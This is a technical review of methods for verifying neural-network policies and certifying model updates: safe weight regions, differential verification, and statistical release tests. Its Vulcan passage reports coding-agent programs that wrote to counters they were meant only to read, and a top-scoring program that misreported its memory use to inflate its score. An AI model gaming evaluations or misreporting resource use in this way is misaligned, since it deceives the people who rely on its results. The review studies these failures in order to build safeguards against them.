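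However, such a network can represent fewer policies. With ReLU units and no negative weights, the output can only curve upwards as the input rises. It can't rise at first and then level off, as an allocation should when a group already has enough. Capping the output after the last layer partly solves this, as does using other kinds of network unit. The method also doesn't apply directly to CMARS, which scores 30 allocations and picks the one with the highest score. All 30 scores may rise with demand, but the chosen allocation can still fall from 29 units to 3 if the score for 3 rises faster.

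### Training with a verifier in the loop

A developer who doesn't want to restrict the network can reward it for being verifiable. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) does this with Orca, a learned policy that limits how much data a sender may have in transit. A conventional algorithm proposes a limit, and Orca multiplies it by 4ᵃ, where a is the network's output between −1 and 1, so the final limit can range from a quarter of the proposed one to four times it.

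Under one of their limits, the amount must not grow after several steps of long queueing delays or shrink after several steps of short ones. During training, a verifier passes a whole range of delays through the network and computes an interval for the resulting change. The share of that interval within the limit becomes part of the reward. If the delays are long and the change could be anything from −6 to +2 units, the share is 6/8, or 0.75. A pass-or-fail result would give training little information, because almost every early attempt fails. In the main experiments, this share made up a quarter of the reward, and the usual measure of performance made up the rest.

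To test the result, the researchers divided the range of delays into 50 parts and counted a step as certified only if all 50 passed. For long delays, 50–66% of steps were certified, 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share. A separate model, trained to resist measurement noise, had 44–70% of its steps certified, compared with less than 5% for Orca. In use, with random noise of up to 5% in the measured delays, Orca's use of the available capacity fell by up to 18%, while the new model's fell by at most 2%.

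The model trained on the delay limit also had lower 95th-percentile delays than Orca, by 29–78% on links with large buffers and 7–38% on links with small ones. But it used 7.5% less capacity on links with large buffers and rapidly changing capacity. Doubling the verifier's share of the reward cut delays by another 32% but lowered capacity use by 8.2%. Training slowed from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2.

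These certificates are narrower than the proofs for Aurora because, at each step, the verifier varies only the delay and keeps the other inputs at their measured values. Between a third and a half of the steps with long delays still have no full certificate. Not all of these steps break the limit, since intervals overestimate the range of the network's outputs. Yang and colleagues also note that their method doesn't support limits over time, which would need an environment model. The later version, *Canopy*, still puts a graded certificate into the reward.

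As Orca trained in the ordinary way, its reward rose while its verifier score fell. This incidental finding supports the approach, because if a developer verifies only after training, each round of training may make verification harder.

The competition report has similar evidence for sequences of decisions. One benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second by updating the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

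### Retraining on counterexamples

A verifier's counterexamples can also serve as training data. The developer adds each one with a corrected answer, retrains the network, and runs the verifier again, repeating the process until no more counterexamples are found. Yang and colleagues describe Ouroboros, a 2023 system that works this way. They note that its method for choosing where to look for counterexamples applies only to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a right answer.

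The correct decision for an allocation policy is often unknown. When DeepRM tries to start a job on a full machine, it should clearly wait instead. But the jump from 3 units to 29 in CMARS shows only that the two allocations are too far apart, so someone still has to decide which one is wrong.

Correcting the network's output at one point also doesn't guarantee correct outputs at nearby points. The hypothetical network with the spike could learn to allocate 3 units at a demand of 0.501 and still allocate 16 at 0.5005. The developer also has to rerun every proof after each round, and the process may never end. If it does end, the final proof is as valid as any other, because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

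### Replacing the network with code

Developers can also have a language model write the policy as ordinary code instead of using a neural network as the policy. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs by repeated trial, found a scheduling heuristic in code for the company's data centres. People can read such code, test parts of it separately, and check it with long-established tools for checking programs.

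The code may have faults of its own. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Vulcan*, asked a coding agent ten times to write a rule for which items to drop from a full cache. Four of the ten programs changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. One freed the same memory twice, a bug the tests never triggered. In a separate experiment, the best-scoring program reported using 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. This let it store more than the cache could hold and inflated its score.

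Vulcan's remedy is a small language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Any valid program in it is memory-safe, doesn't leak memory and always finishes, provided the same is true of the trusted library it calls. The model writes only a function that scores candidates or computes one number, and engineers write the rest.

This restriction did not visibly hurt performance in a test on cloud scheduling, where a job must finish by a deadline and can use cheap machines that may disappear at any moment. Compared with a simple baseline, Vulcan's policy saved 4.9 times as much as the best hand-written rule and 1.7 times as much as a policy from an unrestricted search. Finding it took 2.5 hours and $11. Its central rule is easy to read. It treats cheap machines as scarce if they have been available less than 35% of the time, or if they have been available less than half the time with no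 long enough unbroken stretch. A much tighter restriction did hurt performance. When Dwivedula and colleagues let the model choose only among eight candidates that an old caching rule had already picked, the model barely improved on that rule.

The three guarantees don't limit how long a job waits, since a scoring function can use memory safely, leak nothing and finish every time while always ranking one job last. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *MorphSched*. Their system uses a language model to write complete Linux schedulers, and the operating system's verifier checks each one for memory errors and endless loops before loading it. Across 120 combinations of machine and workload, the schedulers improved the main program's performance by 26.5% on average. But the researchers warn that a model told only to speed up the main program may do so by starving everything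 else.

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if background work keeps a set share of its normal throughput, 85% in one example. Passing this benchmark doesn't prove that the scheduler will always meet the limit. The limit also applies only to total throughput, so the check can miss a severe slowdown in a single task. If ten background tasks normally progress equally and one nearly stops while the others continue as usual, the total is still about 90%, which passes the 85% threshold. Linux can remove a scheduler that stalls a task completely, but a task could run just often enough to avoid triggering this and still be extremely slow.

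Both systems lack a proof that every task runs in time. Engineers have long written such proofs, called schedulability analyses, by hand for real-time systems such as those in cars. *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) uses language models to turn published analyses into scripts that the proof checker Rocq can check, drawing on 13,134 informal proof sketches from 1,191 papers. It deals with schedulers designed by people. Applying it to generated code would also require a model of the environment, including how often tasks arrive and how long they run. Readable code makes the rest of the proof easier. For example, the rule that let job A meet its deadline was one line long, and proving that it did so took only two steps of induction.

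## Proving that an update is safe before applying it

A proof about a policy covers one fixed set of weights, so it no longer applies once the developer retrains. One solution is to prove the limit for a whole region of weights before the next update is known. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a box, defined by a minimum and maximum value for each parameter, in which every model meets the specification. They then move any proposed update to the nearest point in the box. The resulting model meets the specification whatever data or training method produced the proposal.

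### Interval bounds over weights

Checking a box of updates works like passing intervals of inputs through a network, except that the weights vary and the input stays fixed. Suppose a network has an input of 2, weights of 1 and 3, and one ReLU unit between them, and that an update may change the first weight by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 0.2 in either direction. The ReLU unit's input lies between 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, and the unit passes it on unchanged because it is positive. The output therefore lies between 1.8 × 2.8 = 5.04 and 2.2 × 3.2 = 7.04, so every update in the box keeps it above a floor of 5.

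Now suppose retraining proposes weights of 1.3 and 3.1. The nearest permitted value to 1.3 is 1.1, and 3.1 is already within its range, so the developer uses 1.1 and 3.1, which give an output of 6.82. This step, called clamping, treats each weight separately and takes almost no time. It can also undo harmless changes, as it does here, because the proposed weights would have given 8.06, which also meets the floor.

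For a classifier, the same calculation gives every class a lowest and a highest possible score. A test case counts as correct for every model in the box only if the lowest score of the right class is higher than the highest score of every other class. The share of such cases is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box. This bound can be lower than the accuracy of even the worst model, because one model may misread scan A and another may misread scan B, and both errors count even if no single model makes both. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

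When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own box of permitted weights, and later updates must stay where the boxes overlap. If one task permits values from 0.9 to 1.1 for a weight and another permits 1.0 to 1.3, only 1.0 to 1.1 remains. The overlap can only shrink, and learning stops if it becomes empty. A developer who has kept some of the old data can instead use it to compute a new box that surrounds the current weights and covers all the earlier tasks.

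### Searching for a useful box

A box that contains only the current model is safe but permits no updates, so the search is for a large box. In the small example, the floor of 5 requires the lowest permitted values of the two weights to have a product of at least 2.5. Values of 0.9 and 2.8 satisfy this, as do 0.84 and 3.0, since both products are 2.52. The second pair lets the first weight fall further but doesn't let the other weight fall at all. Which box is better depends on which weight the next update needs to change.

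For a real network, the search adjusts the ends of all the intervals in small steps to maximise

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case loss),

where δ is the highest loss allowed and the worst-case loss comes from the interval bounds. While the worst-case loss exceeds δ, the algorithm raises λ, which makes a breach more costly and shrinks the box. When there is room to spare, λ falls and the box grows. Accuracy changes in jumps and so gives the search no direction, which is why the researchers replace it with the average probability that the model assigns to the right class.

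The search can end on a box that slightly breaks the limit, so the developer then computes the bound on actual accuracy for the finished box. Because only this calculation counts as the certificate, a poor search can produce a box too small to be useful, but it can't make an unsafe box pass.

The largest box is often not the most useful one. In one run of 1,000 steps, the box was still growing at the end, but the boxes that allowed the best results on the next task had appeared early. The later growth seems to have been mainly in weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way and, when an update arrives, choose either the one nearest to the proposal or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

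A safe region for updates is far more useful when it is chosen with some knowledge of the next task, and can be nearly useless without it. In a test on handwritten digits, a model that had learned one pair of digits reached only 20% accuracy on a second pair when nothing guided the search. The researchers then used a small sample of the second pair to estimate which weights mattered for it, and held the other 82.5% fixed. Accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Holding 95% fixed left too little room to learn, and accuracy fell to 7% or less. Without the sample, the best setting reached 39%.

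### Correcting for a finite sample

The limit concerns expected accuracy on all future cases of the old task, but the developer has only a finite set of test cases. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin that the developer must add:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of test cases and β is the permitted probability of a wrong certificate. With 1,000 cases and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an accuracy of 90%, the box must therefore show a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9% on the test cases. With 10,000 cases, 91.2% is enough.

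The interval bounds give each test case a single worst-case result, so one correction covers every model in the box. A thousand updates inside the box therefore use no more of the permitted error than one does. Running a separate statistical test on each update would add a new chance of error every time.

This reasoning requires the developer to fix the box before looking at the test cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for cases held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and for finding the box. Saving several boxes also widens the margin. The digit experiments saved 10, one every 20 steps for 200 steps. To keep the chance that any of the 10 certificates is wrong to 5%, each needs β = 0.5%, which widens the margin to 5.1 points with 1,000 cases.

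### What the experiments updated

In the main digit experiment, the researchers divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and one fully connected layer. All three could change within the box. In the easiest version, the network was given the pair each image came from, and with every method designed to reduce forgetting, it could still classify the earlier digits. In the harder versions, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones or choose among all the digits so far, and average accuracy fell as it trained on more pairs.

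Over 100 runs, the box method was competitive with the usual methods, which offer no guarantee. InterContiNet, an older method that also guarantees a minimum accuracy, often produced intervals so narrow that the network could barely learn. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds with the box method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with no protection. Finding the box took 13 of the 43 seconds.

The experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, used a much larger network called ResNet18, but after the first task the researchers updated only its last layer, which the appendix describes as a small classifier on top of the network. On the task of telling animals from vehicles, the box method was more accurate than the others, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others actually reached.

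The researchers also describe experiments on fine-tuning foundation models, in which they updated only a linear layer and left the language models unchanged. Each model turned a text into a list of numbers, which the layer then classified. The researchers trained this layer to detect hate speech in one dataset, computed a box, and then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. They did this with five language models and ran a similar test on the sentiment of texts in several languages. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its original accuracy, though securing this guarantee sometimes slightly reduced performance on the new dataset.

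A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds, because the bounds give the exact worst-case scores for each text. These results are useful for anyone who puts a small classifier on top of a fixed model, but they are not evidence that the method could preserve a language model's behaviour while the model's own weights change.

### Why early layers freeze

Interval bounds get looser with depth because the method ignores how the values in each layer depend on each other. Suppose two units hold the values p and q, each uncertain by ±0.1 because the weights before them may vary. The next layer computes p + q and p − q, and the layer after that recovers p and q by taking half the sum and half the difference of those results. If constants keep every ReLU unit active, the true uncertainty is still ±0.1. The interval method gives ±0.2 for both p + q and p − q, treats them as independent,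 and ends with ±0.2 for p and q. Over ten such pairs of layers, the computed uncertainty would grow from ±0.1 to ±102.4.

Uncertainty in an early weight passes through all these layers, while uncertainty in a last-layer weight passes through none, so the search gains most by letting late weights vary and holding early ones almost still. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep enough network to be effectively frozen. That may be acceptable if an update only has to recombine existing features, but it is a serious restriction if the network has to detect new ones, as a hospital's new scanners might require.

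### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

Differential verification compares a candidate network directly with the incumbent, which suits limits on how far outputs may change. The simple approach is to bound each network's output separately and subtract the bounds. Suppose the incumbent has the weights 1 and 3, the candidate has 1.1 and 3.1, and the input ranges from 0 to 2. The incumbent's output lies between 0 and 6 and the candidate's between 0 and 6.82, so separate bounds allow a difference anywhere from −6 to 6.82.

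*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the difference layer by layer. After the ReLU unit, the candidate's value exceeds the incumbent's by 0.1 times the input, or at most 0.2. The next layer multiplies this difference by 3.1 and, because its own weight also changed, adds 0.1 times the incumbent's value, which is at most 2. The total is at most 3.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.82, which equals the largest true difference.

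Such a bound can also extend an old proof to the new model. If the old model never allocates more than 16 units, and the new model's allocation never differs from the old model's by more than 2 units, the new model meets a limit of 18.

Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pairs of networks in which the second was the first with some weights deleted, sometimes with further training. For digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 limits on how much the two networks' outputs could differ, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples, 62 compared with 110. Its advantage in proving limits may shrink as the two networks' weights differ more, so heavy retraining is a harder case than deleting weights.

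A bound on the difference between two classifiers' scores isn't enough to prove that they always choose the same class. Near the boundary between two classes, the scores are almost equal, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Tracking the difference slowed down proofs that the classifiers always agree. Over a wide input range, they usually don't, since deleting weights nearly always changes some decisions.

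Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker limit that requires the update to choose the same class as the incumbent only where the incumbent's confidence is at least δ. At that confidence, the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this lead is 2.2, so the choice can't change if the update shifts every lead by less than 2.2. On networks that sort particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 limits of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The limit relies on the incumbent's confidence being trustworthy, and it covers few inputs if the incumbent is rarely that confident. Some of the proofs held only for a confidence of 99.99999%.

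The same idea could apply to the radio controller CMARS, but its scores aren't probabilities, so the developer would have to choose the required lead directly. In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one.

### Reusing an earlier proof

A developer who needs a new proof after an update can save work by reusing part of the old one. Many of a complete verifier's calculations show only that a case must be split further. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that records the splits used to prove the limit for the old network, drops those that helped little, and starts from the rest when checking the new network. In the paper's illustrative example, this takes three bound calculations instead of the nine needed from scratch.

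The IVAN tool recomputes every bound with the new weights, so its result doesn't depend on the old proof being correct. If the old splits don't suit the new weights, the check only takes longer.

The researchers tested IVAN mainly on quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh proof on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2. The researchers then changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as a fresh proof on all five image classifiers. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, and took about 1.8 times as long on one of them.

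An old proof can also show how large an update is safe. The two-input policy that allocates 10 + 6h₁ + 4h₂ units never exceeds 16, which leaves a margin of 2 below its limit of 18. Since the ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, the vector (h₁, h₂) has a length of at most √2. A change in the last layer's weights can therefore add at most √2 times its own length to the allocation, so any change of length up to 2/√2, or about 1.41, is safe. Raising the weights from 6 and 4 to 6.9 and 4.9 is a change of length 1.27, so the policy stays within its limit. Ugare and colleagues give a general bound of this form, which uses the margin of an existing proof to define a small region of safe changes.

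Other kinds of saved work can't be reused after the weights change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLU units for which no counterexample exists. They prove that a later check can reuse a conflict if the network is the same and the new question is narrower, such as one that covers a smaller input range.

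For a stricter limit of 17, the two-input policy has such a conflict because it never allocates more than 16 when its second unit is inactive. If retraining raises the weight of 6 to 8, the policy allocates 17.92 at x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 0, where the second unit is still inactive. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this counterexample and might wrongly report that the policy stays within the limit.

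Conflicts are still useful when a developer asks a series of questions about one candidate. Elsaleh and colleagues cut the average time for finding the largest safe perturbation of a digit image from 316 to 234 seconds. They also cut the average time for checking limits for a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier repeatedly divides the input range, from 84 to 44 seconds.

### Bounding what training can reach

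A safe box must hold for any training data, but a developer usually already has most of the data and worries about a few bad records. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a box containing every set of weights that training could produce if someone altered, removed or replaced up to n records.

The calculation follows training step by step. Suppose a weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and four records produce gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3, so the weight normally moves to 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. If one record might be missing, the average lies between 2 (without the 6) and 3.67 (without the 1), so the new weight lies between 0.633 and 0.8. At the next step, the method has to bound each gradient for every weight in that interval, and the interval usually widens.

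When records can be replaced, training must cap each record's gradient, because a single extreme record could otherwise move the weights by any amount. The bounds also assume that the data order, starting weights and training settings stay the same. Retraining from the incumbent already fixes the starting weights, but the developer must also fix the order of the records.

When a model has many weights, the interval method may assume that a different record is missing for each weight, which can make the box far too large. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on a model with 10 parameters and 128 training records, one of which might have the wrong label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave a box whose widths added up to 339.7. Solving an exact description of the whole training run as a mixed-integer program took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3.

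The larger experiments all use intervals, and two of them update only part of the network. In one, the researchers trained an image classifier on retinal scans and then retrained its last layer to recognise a further abnormality. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch showed the new abnormality. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy with up to about 600 mislabelled scans per batch. A hospital could use this figure to decide how carefully to check its labels. The guarantee was weaker against small changes to the images themselves, and fell below the original accuracy when about 500 scans could have altered pixels and correct labels.

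These bounds complement the safe box. If every set of weights that training can reach lies inside the box, the developer never has to clamp the weights, and the update keeps everything learned in training.

### A region fixed in advance or a fresh proof

Finding a safe region takes one search, and after that each update only needs to be clamped to stay inside it. This suits a policy that adjusts its weights every minute, or a model that many customers fine-tune without supervision. A regulator could also approve the region before any update exists, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest for the FDA's change control plans.

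In return, the developer gives up every model outside the region, including good ones, and performance on the new task may drop sharply. A box also applies to only one list of parameters, so it doesn't cover a network with an extra layer or input. If the limit becomes stricter, the developer needs a new box, which requires test data from the old task.

With a fresh proof, an operator can accept any candidate that meets the limit, however far its weights have moved. But the verifier has to run after every update and may not finish, and the incumbent has to stay in use while it runs. An operator that retrains a small radio controller once a month can easily wait some hours for the result. The hospital can't use a fresh proof, because its scan classifier has no specification that a verifier could prove. Its alternative to a region is a statistical test of each candidate. A developer can also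 keep the incumbent's weights and check each adapted prediction against the incumbent at run time, as Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026) do in *Reference-Tail Trust*.

A developer can combine regions with fresh proofs. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that reuses a proof as long as every weight stays within a set interval, and computes new intervals around the current weights when an update moves a weight outside its interval. Wider intervals need recomputing less often but give looser bounds. In the small example, the proposal of 1.3 and 3.1 lies outside the original box. A new box of the same size around it has a lowest output of 2 × 1.2 × 2.9 = 6.96, which is above the floor of 5, so the developer could accept the whole update instead of cutting it back.

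## Testing one update, then controlling risk over many

In the hospital's test of its scan classifier, the incumbent read 90 of the 100 children's scans correctly and the candidate read 85. Suppose the incumbent alone was right on 9 scans and the candidate alone on 4. The measured change in accuracy is −5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 3.6 points. The hospital tolerates a loss of 2 points.

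Under one possible rule, the hospital releases the candidate unless the data show a loss of more than 2 points. With 95% confidence, the true change is at most −5 + 1.645 × 3.6 = +0.9 points. The loss could therefore be smaller than 2 points, so the hospital releases the candidate. Under a non-inferiority test, the hospital releases the candidate only if the lower bound on the change is above −2 points. With 95% confidence, the true change is at least −5 − 5.9 = −10.9 points, so the hospital keeps the incumbent.

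Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations with 512 test cases per subgroup. Their candidate lost 2.2 points in one subgroup, where the tolerance was 2, and gained 8 points in each of the others. With 32 subgroups, the first rule released this candidate in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. With a single subgroup, the first rule still released it in 92.7% of trials. Adding subgroups made the first rule worse because it divides its 5% false-alarm rate among them, so an alarm in any one subgroup requires stronger evidence of harm.

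The 99.7% miss rate in this simulation is for a breach only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance. The first rule's miss rate for a serious failure would be different, but it can still be high. In another of their examples, the score drops by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The first rule releases the candidate 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

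The non-inferiority test also rejects some good updates. In the same simulated setting, a candidate that gains 1 point in every subgroup passes about 96% of the time with one subgroup, 70% with eight, and 24% with 32 whose results are independent.

### One frozen candidate, tested in every subgroup

The 32 subgroup tests can each use the 5% level, rather than a stricter one, because the candidate has to pass all of them. If it breaches the tolerance for children, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the children's test, and so of passing all 32, whatever the results for adults.

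A correction for multiple tests is necessary when passing any one of them is enough for a release, as when a developer tries many candidates on the same test data. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced the rate of harmful releases to 3.0%.

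The developer can also fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Or the developer can compare all the candidates on separate development data and run the release test only on the best one. The search can then be as long as the developer likes, because it doesn't use the release data. If the chosen candidate fails, testing a repaired version requires new data or a plan for further tests that the developer wrote beforehand.

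Both models should read the same scans so that the test can compare them case by case. A scan that both models misread adds nothing to the difference between them. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for language models before and after compression. Each version answers about half the questions correctly, and the two disagree on about 10% of them. With these figures, pairing makes the standard error of the difference 2.2 times smaller than treating the two scores as independent, the same reduction as using five times as many questions.

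### How many test cases one update needs

Zhang and colleagues give a number of test cases per subgroup that is always enough:

n ≥ W²/(2γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))².

W is the width of the range in which each score difference must lie, and γ is the distance between the candidate's true change and the limit. K is the number of subgroups, α is the permitted probability of releasing a harmful model, and β is the permitted probability of rejecting this good candidate.

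If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so W = 2. Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the tolerance is 2 points, so γ = 0.02. With 8 subgroups, α = 5% and an 80% chance of passing, the formula gives

4/(2 × 0.0004) × (1.731 + 1.921)² ≈ 66,700

examples per subgroup, or more than 530,000 in total. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple these numbers. The hospital has 100 children's scans.

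The formula is pessimistic because it covers every possible pair of models, including two that disagree on every scan. If two models disagree on only 10% of scans, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,250 examples per subgroup. This approximation has no exact guarantee for a finite sample, but the gap shows how many fewer examples a developer could use with a valid test that accounts for how often the models disagree.

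In Zhang and colleagues' only experiments on real data, the procedure kept the incumbent model in every run. In one set of runs, they trained a digit classifier further on all ten digits, and average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. They also mixed the old and new weights and tested one mixture per search method. Each digit was a subgroup with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images. With 37 images, the general formula subtracts about 40 points from the measured change, so a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by about 37 points on every digit. No model can do that when the incumbent is already about 95% accurate. The runs therefore show that the fallback works, but not that the procedure can approve a useful update.

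#### Detecting very small losses

The test by Kübler and colleagues uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. Let b be the number that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the changed model gets right. If the change did no harm on average, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b and c should be about equal. For the children's scans, b = 9 and c = 4. Thirteen tosses give nine or more heads 13% of the time, so the test would not flag the changed model.

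With many more cases, the same test can detect very small losses. In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, stored some of its intermediate results with 8 bits per number, and its accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 percentage points. About 455 answers changed from right to wrong, and about 395 changed from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a loss at least this large about 2.5% of the time.

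This detection is borderline. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three related tests gives a p-value below 5%, so a harmless change could trigger a false alarm up to 15% of the time. Correcting for this by multiplying the detection's p-value of 2.5% by three gives 7.5%, which is above the 5% threshold. The evidence for a 0.61-point drop on the same model was far stronger, with a p-value of about 1 in 75,000.

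They also found that rerunning an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model switched 1.3% of its answers between correct and incorrect. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A limit that forbids any changed answer would therefore reject even an unchanged model.

A test for harm checks whether an update causes any loss, while a non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is within a set tolerance. The flagged 70-billion-parameter model has a standard error of 0.14 points, so its loss is at most about 0.52 points with 95% confidence, and it would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 1 point. A test for harm can flag an acceptable update if there is enough data. It can also pass an unacceptable one if there is too little, as it did with the children's scans.

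Questions on which both versions will agree don't help detect harm. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and identified questions whose results never changed. Removing them cut one benchmark almost in half and kept 86–89% of the disagreements that two compressed versions produced. Shortening a test this way requires adjusting the tolerance, because the same number of lost answers becomes a larger percentage of the total.

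### Small losses and rare errors add up

If the developer compares each candidate only with the current model, the small losses tolerated in each update can add up to harm even when every decision is correct. Mistaken approvals also accumulate. If a developer tests forty bad updates independently and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

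Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard treatment, and is then the comparison for the next drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) ask whether medical models could decline the same way. They assume the manufacturer may propose any change, even a harmful one, because companies have sometimes changed products mainly to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors.

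Under their definition, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none by more than the tolerance. A series of acceptable updates can still lower every measure. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points each for sensitivity and specificity. One update raises sensitivity by 1 point and lowers specificity by 2, and the next lowers sensitivity by 2 and raises specificity by 1. Each is acceptable compared with the model it replaces, but together they lower both measures by 1 point. Ten such pairs lower both by 10 points.

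Feng and colleagues simulated simple approval policies that test every update at the same fixed level. One policy compares each candidate with the first approved model, and another compares it with the current one. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control the total error. The team also designed policies that limit the expected number or proportion of bad approvals. These rely partly on alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of an error allowance and each approval restores some. These policies made bio-creep much rarer and still approved most of the good updates.

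These simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees of such methods depend on this assumption holding over the entire series. A hospital that retrains because its scanners and patients have changed violates the assumption.

### Spending an error budget

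An error budget limits the probability of ever accepting a bad update. Before each test, the developer assigns it part of the total δ. One way is to give the k-th test a level of

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

The levels add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so nearly all the terms in the sum cancel. The chance of at least one bad acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances. This holds even if the tests depend on each other, as they do when each candidate starts from the last accepted model. But the developer has to count every test, including failed ones, and can't restart at k = 1 after a run of failures.

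*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies such a budget to systems that change themselves. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a test, which requires evidence that the change is an improvement, not just that any loss is tolerable. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update raises the expected score, so small losses can't accumulate.

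Later tests use stricter levels, so they need more data. The table applies their formula with a total budget of 5%, a candidate with a true gain of 2 points, and an 80% chance of accepting it.

| Test number | Permitted error | Test cases that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 50,900 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 81,700 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 100,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 144,100 |

The number of cases needed grows slowly, with the fortieth test needing about twice as many as the first. If the number of cases stays fixed, good updates soon start to fail. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test detects a gain of 0.10, on a scale where each observation is −1 or +1, with at most 512 observations. It detects the gain 28.7% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would detect it only 14.6% of the time at that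 stricter level.

#### Whether the budget helped

In their first experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when calculating the area under a curve. Its score was the share of 36 calculations accurate to within 0.001. Each of 2,000 simulated runs had 40 rounds of proposed changes. A quick check on eight calculations accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs, while the budgeted test accepted none. The budgeted test also reached a higher final score, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test at the 5% level each time also accepted no bad changes and reached the same score as the budgeted test, with slightly fewer evaluations.

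The results were more mixed for artificial updates with known effects. The budgeted test accepted a useless or harmful update in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the ordinary test. The ordinary test stayed far below 87% because only some of the updates were bad, a quick first check removed many of those, and its chance of error rarely reached the allowed 5%. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented involved updates with no effect. The budgeted test also accepted fewer good updates, 5.0 per run instead of 5.4 when the larger gains were 0.25, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when they were 0.10.

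These experiments show that the budget works as intended, but not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It makes most sense when a single bad update would do serious harm. The ordinary test may be better when the harm would be small and the operator could reverse the update.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on two updates to a real image classifier. The first reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On 25,000 randomly drawn test images, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the incumbent was right 954 times, so the test accepted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but on a fresh draw the counts were 401 and 405, so the test rejected it. On 12,804 images kept aside until the end, it was just 0.04 points better than the incumbent. Most of the apparent gain probably came from picking the best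 of several candidates.

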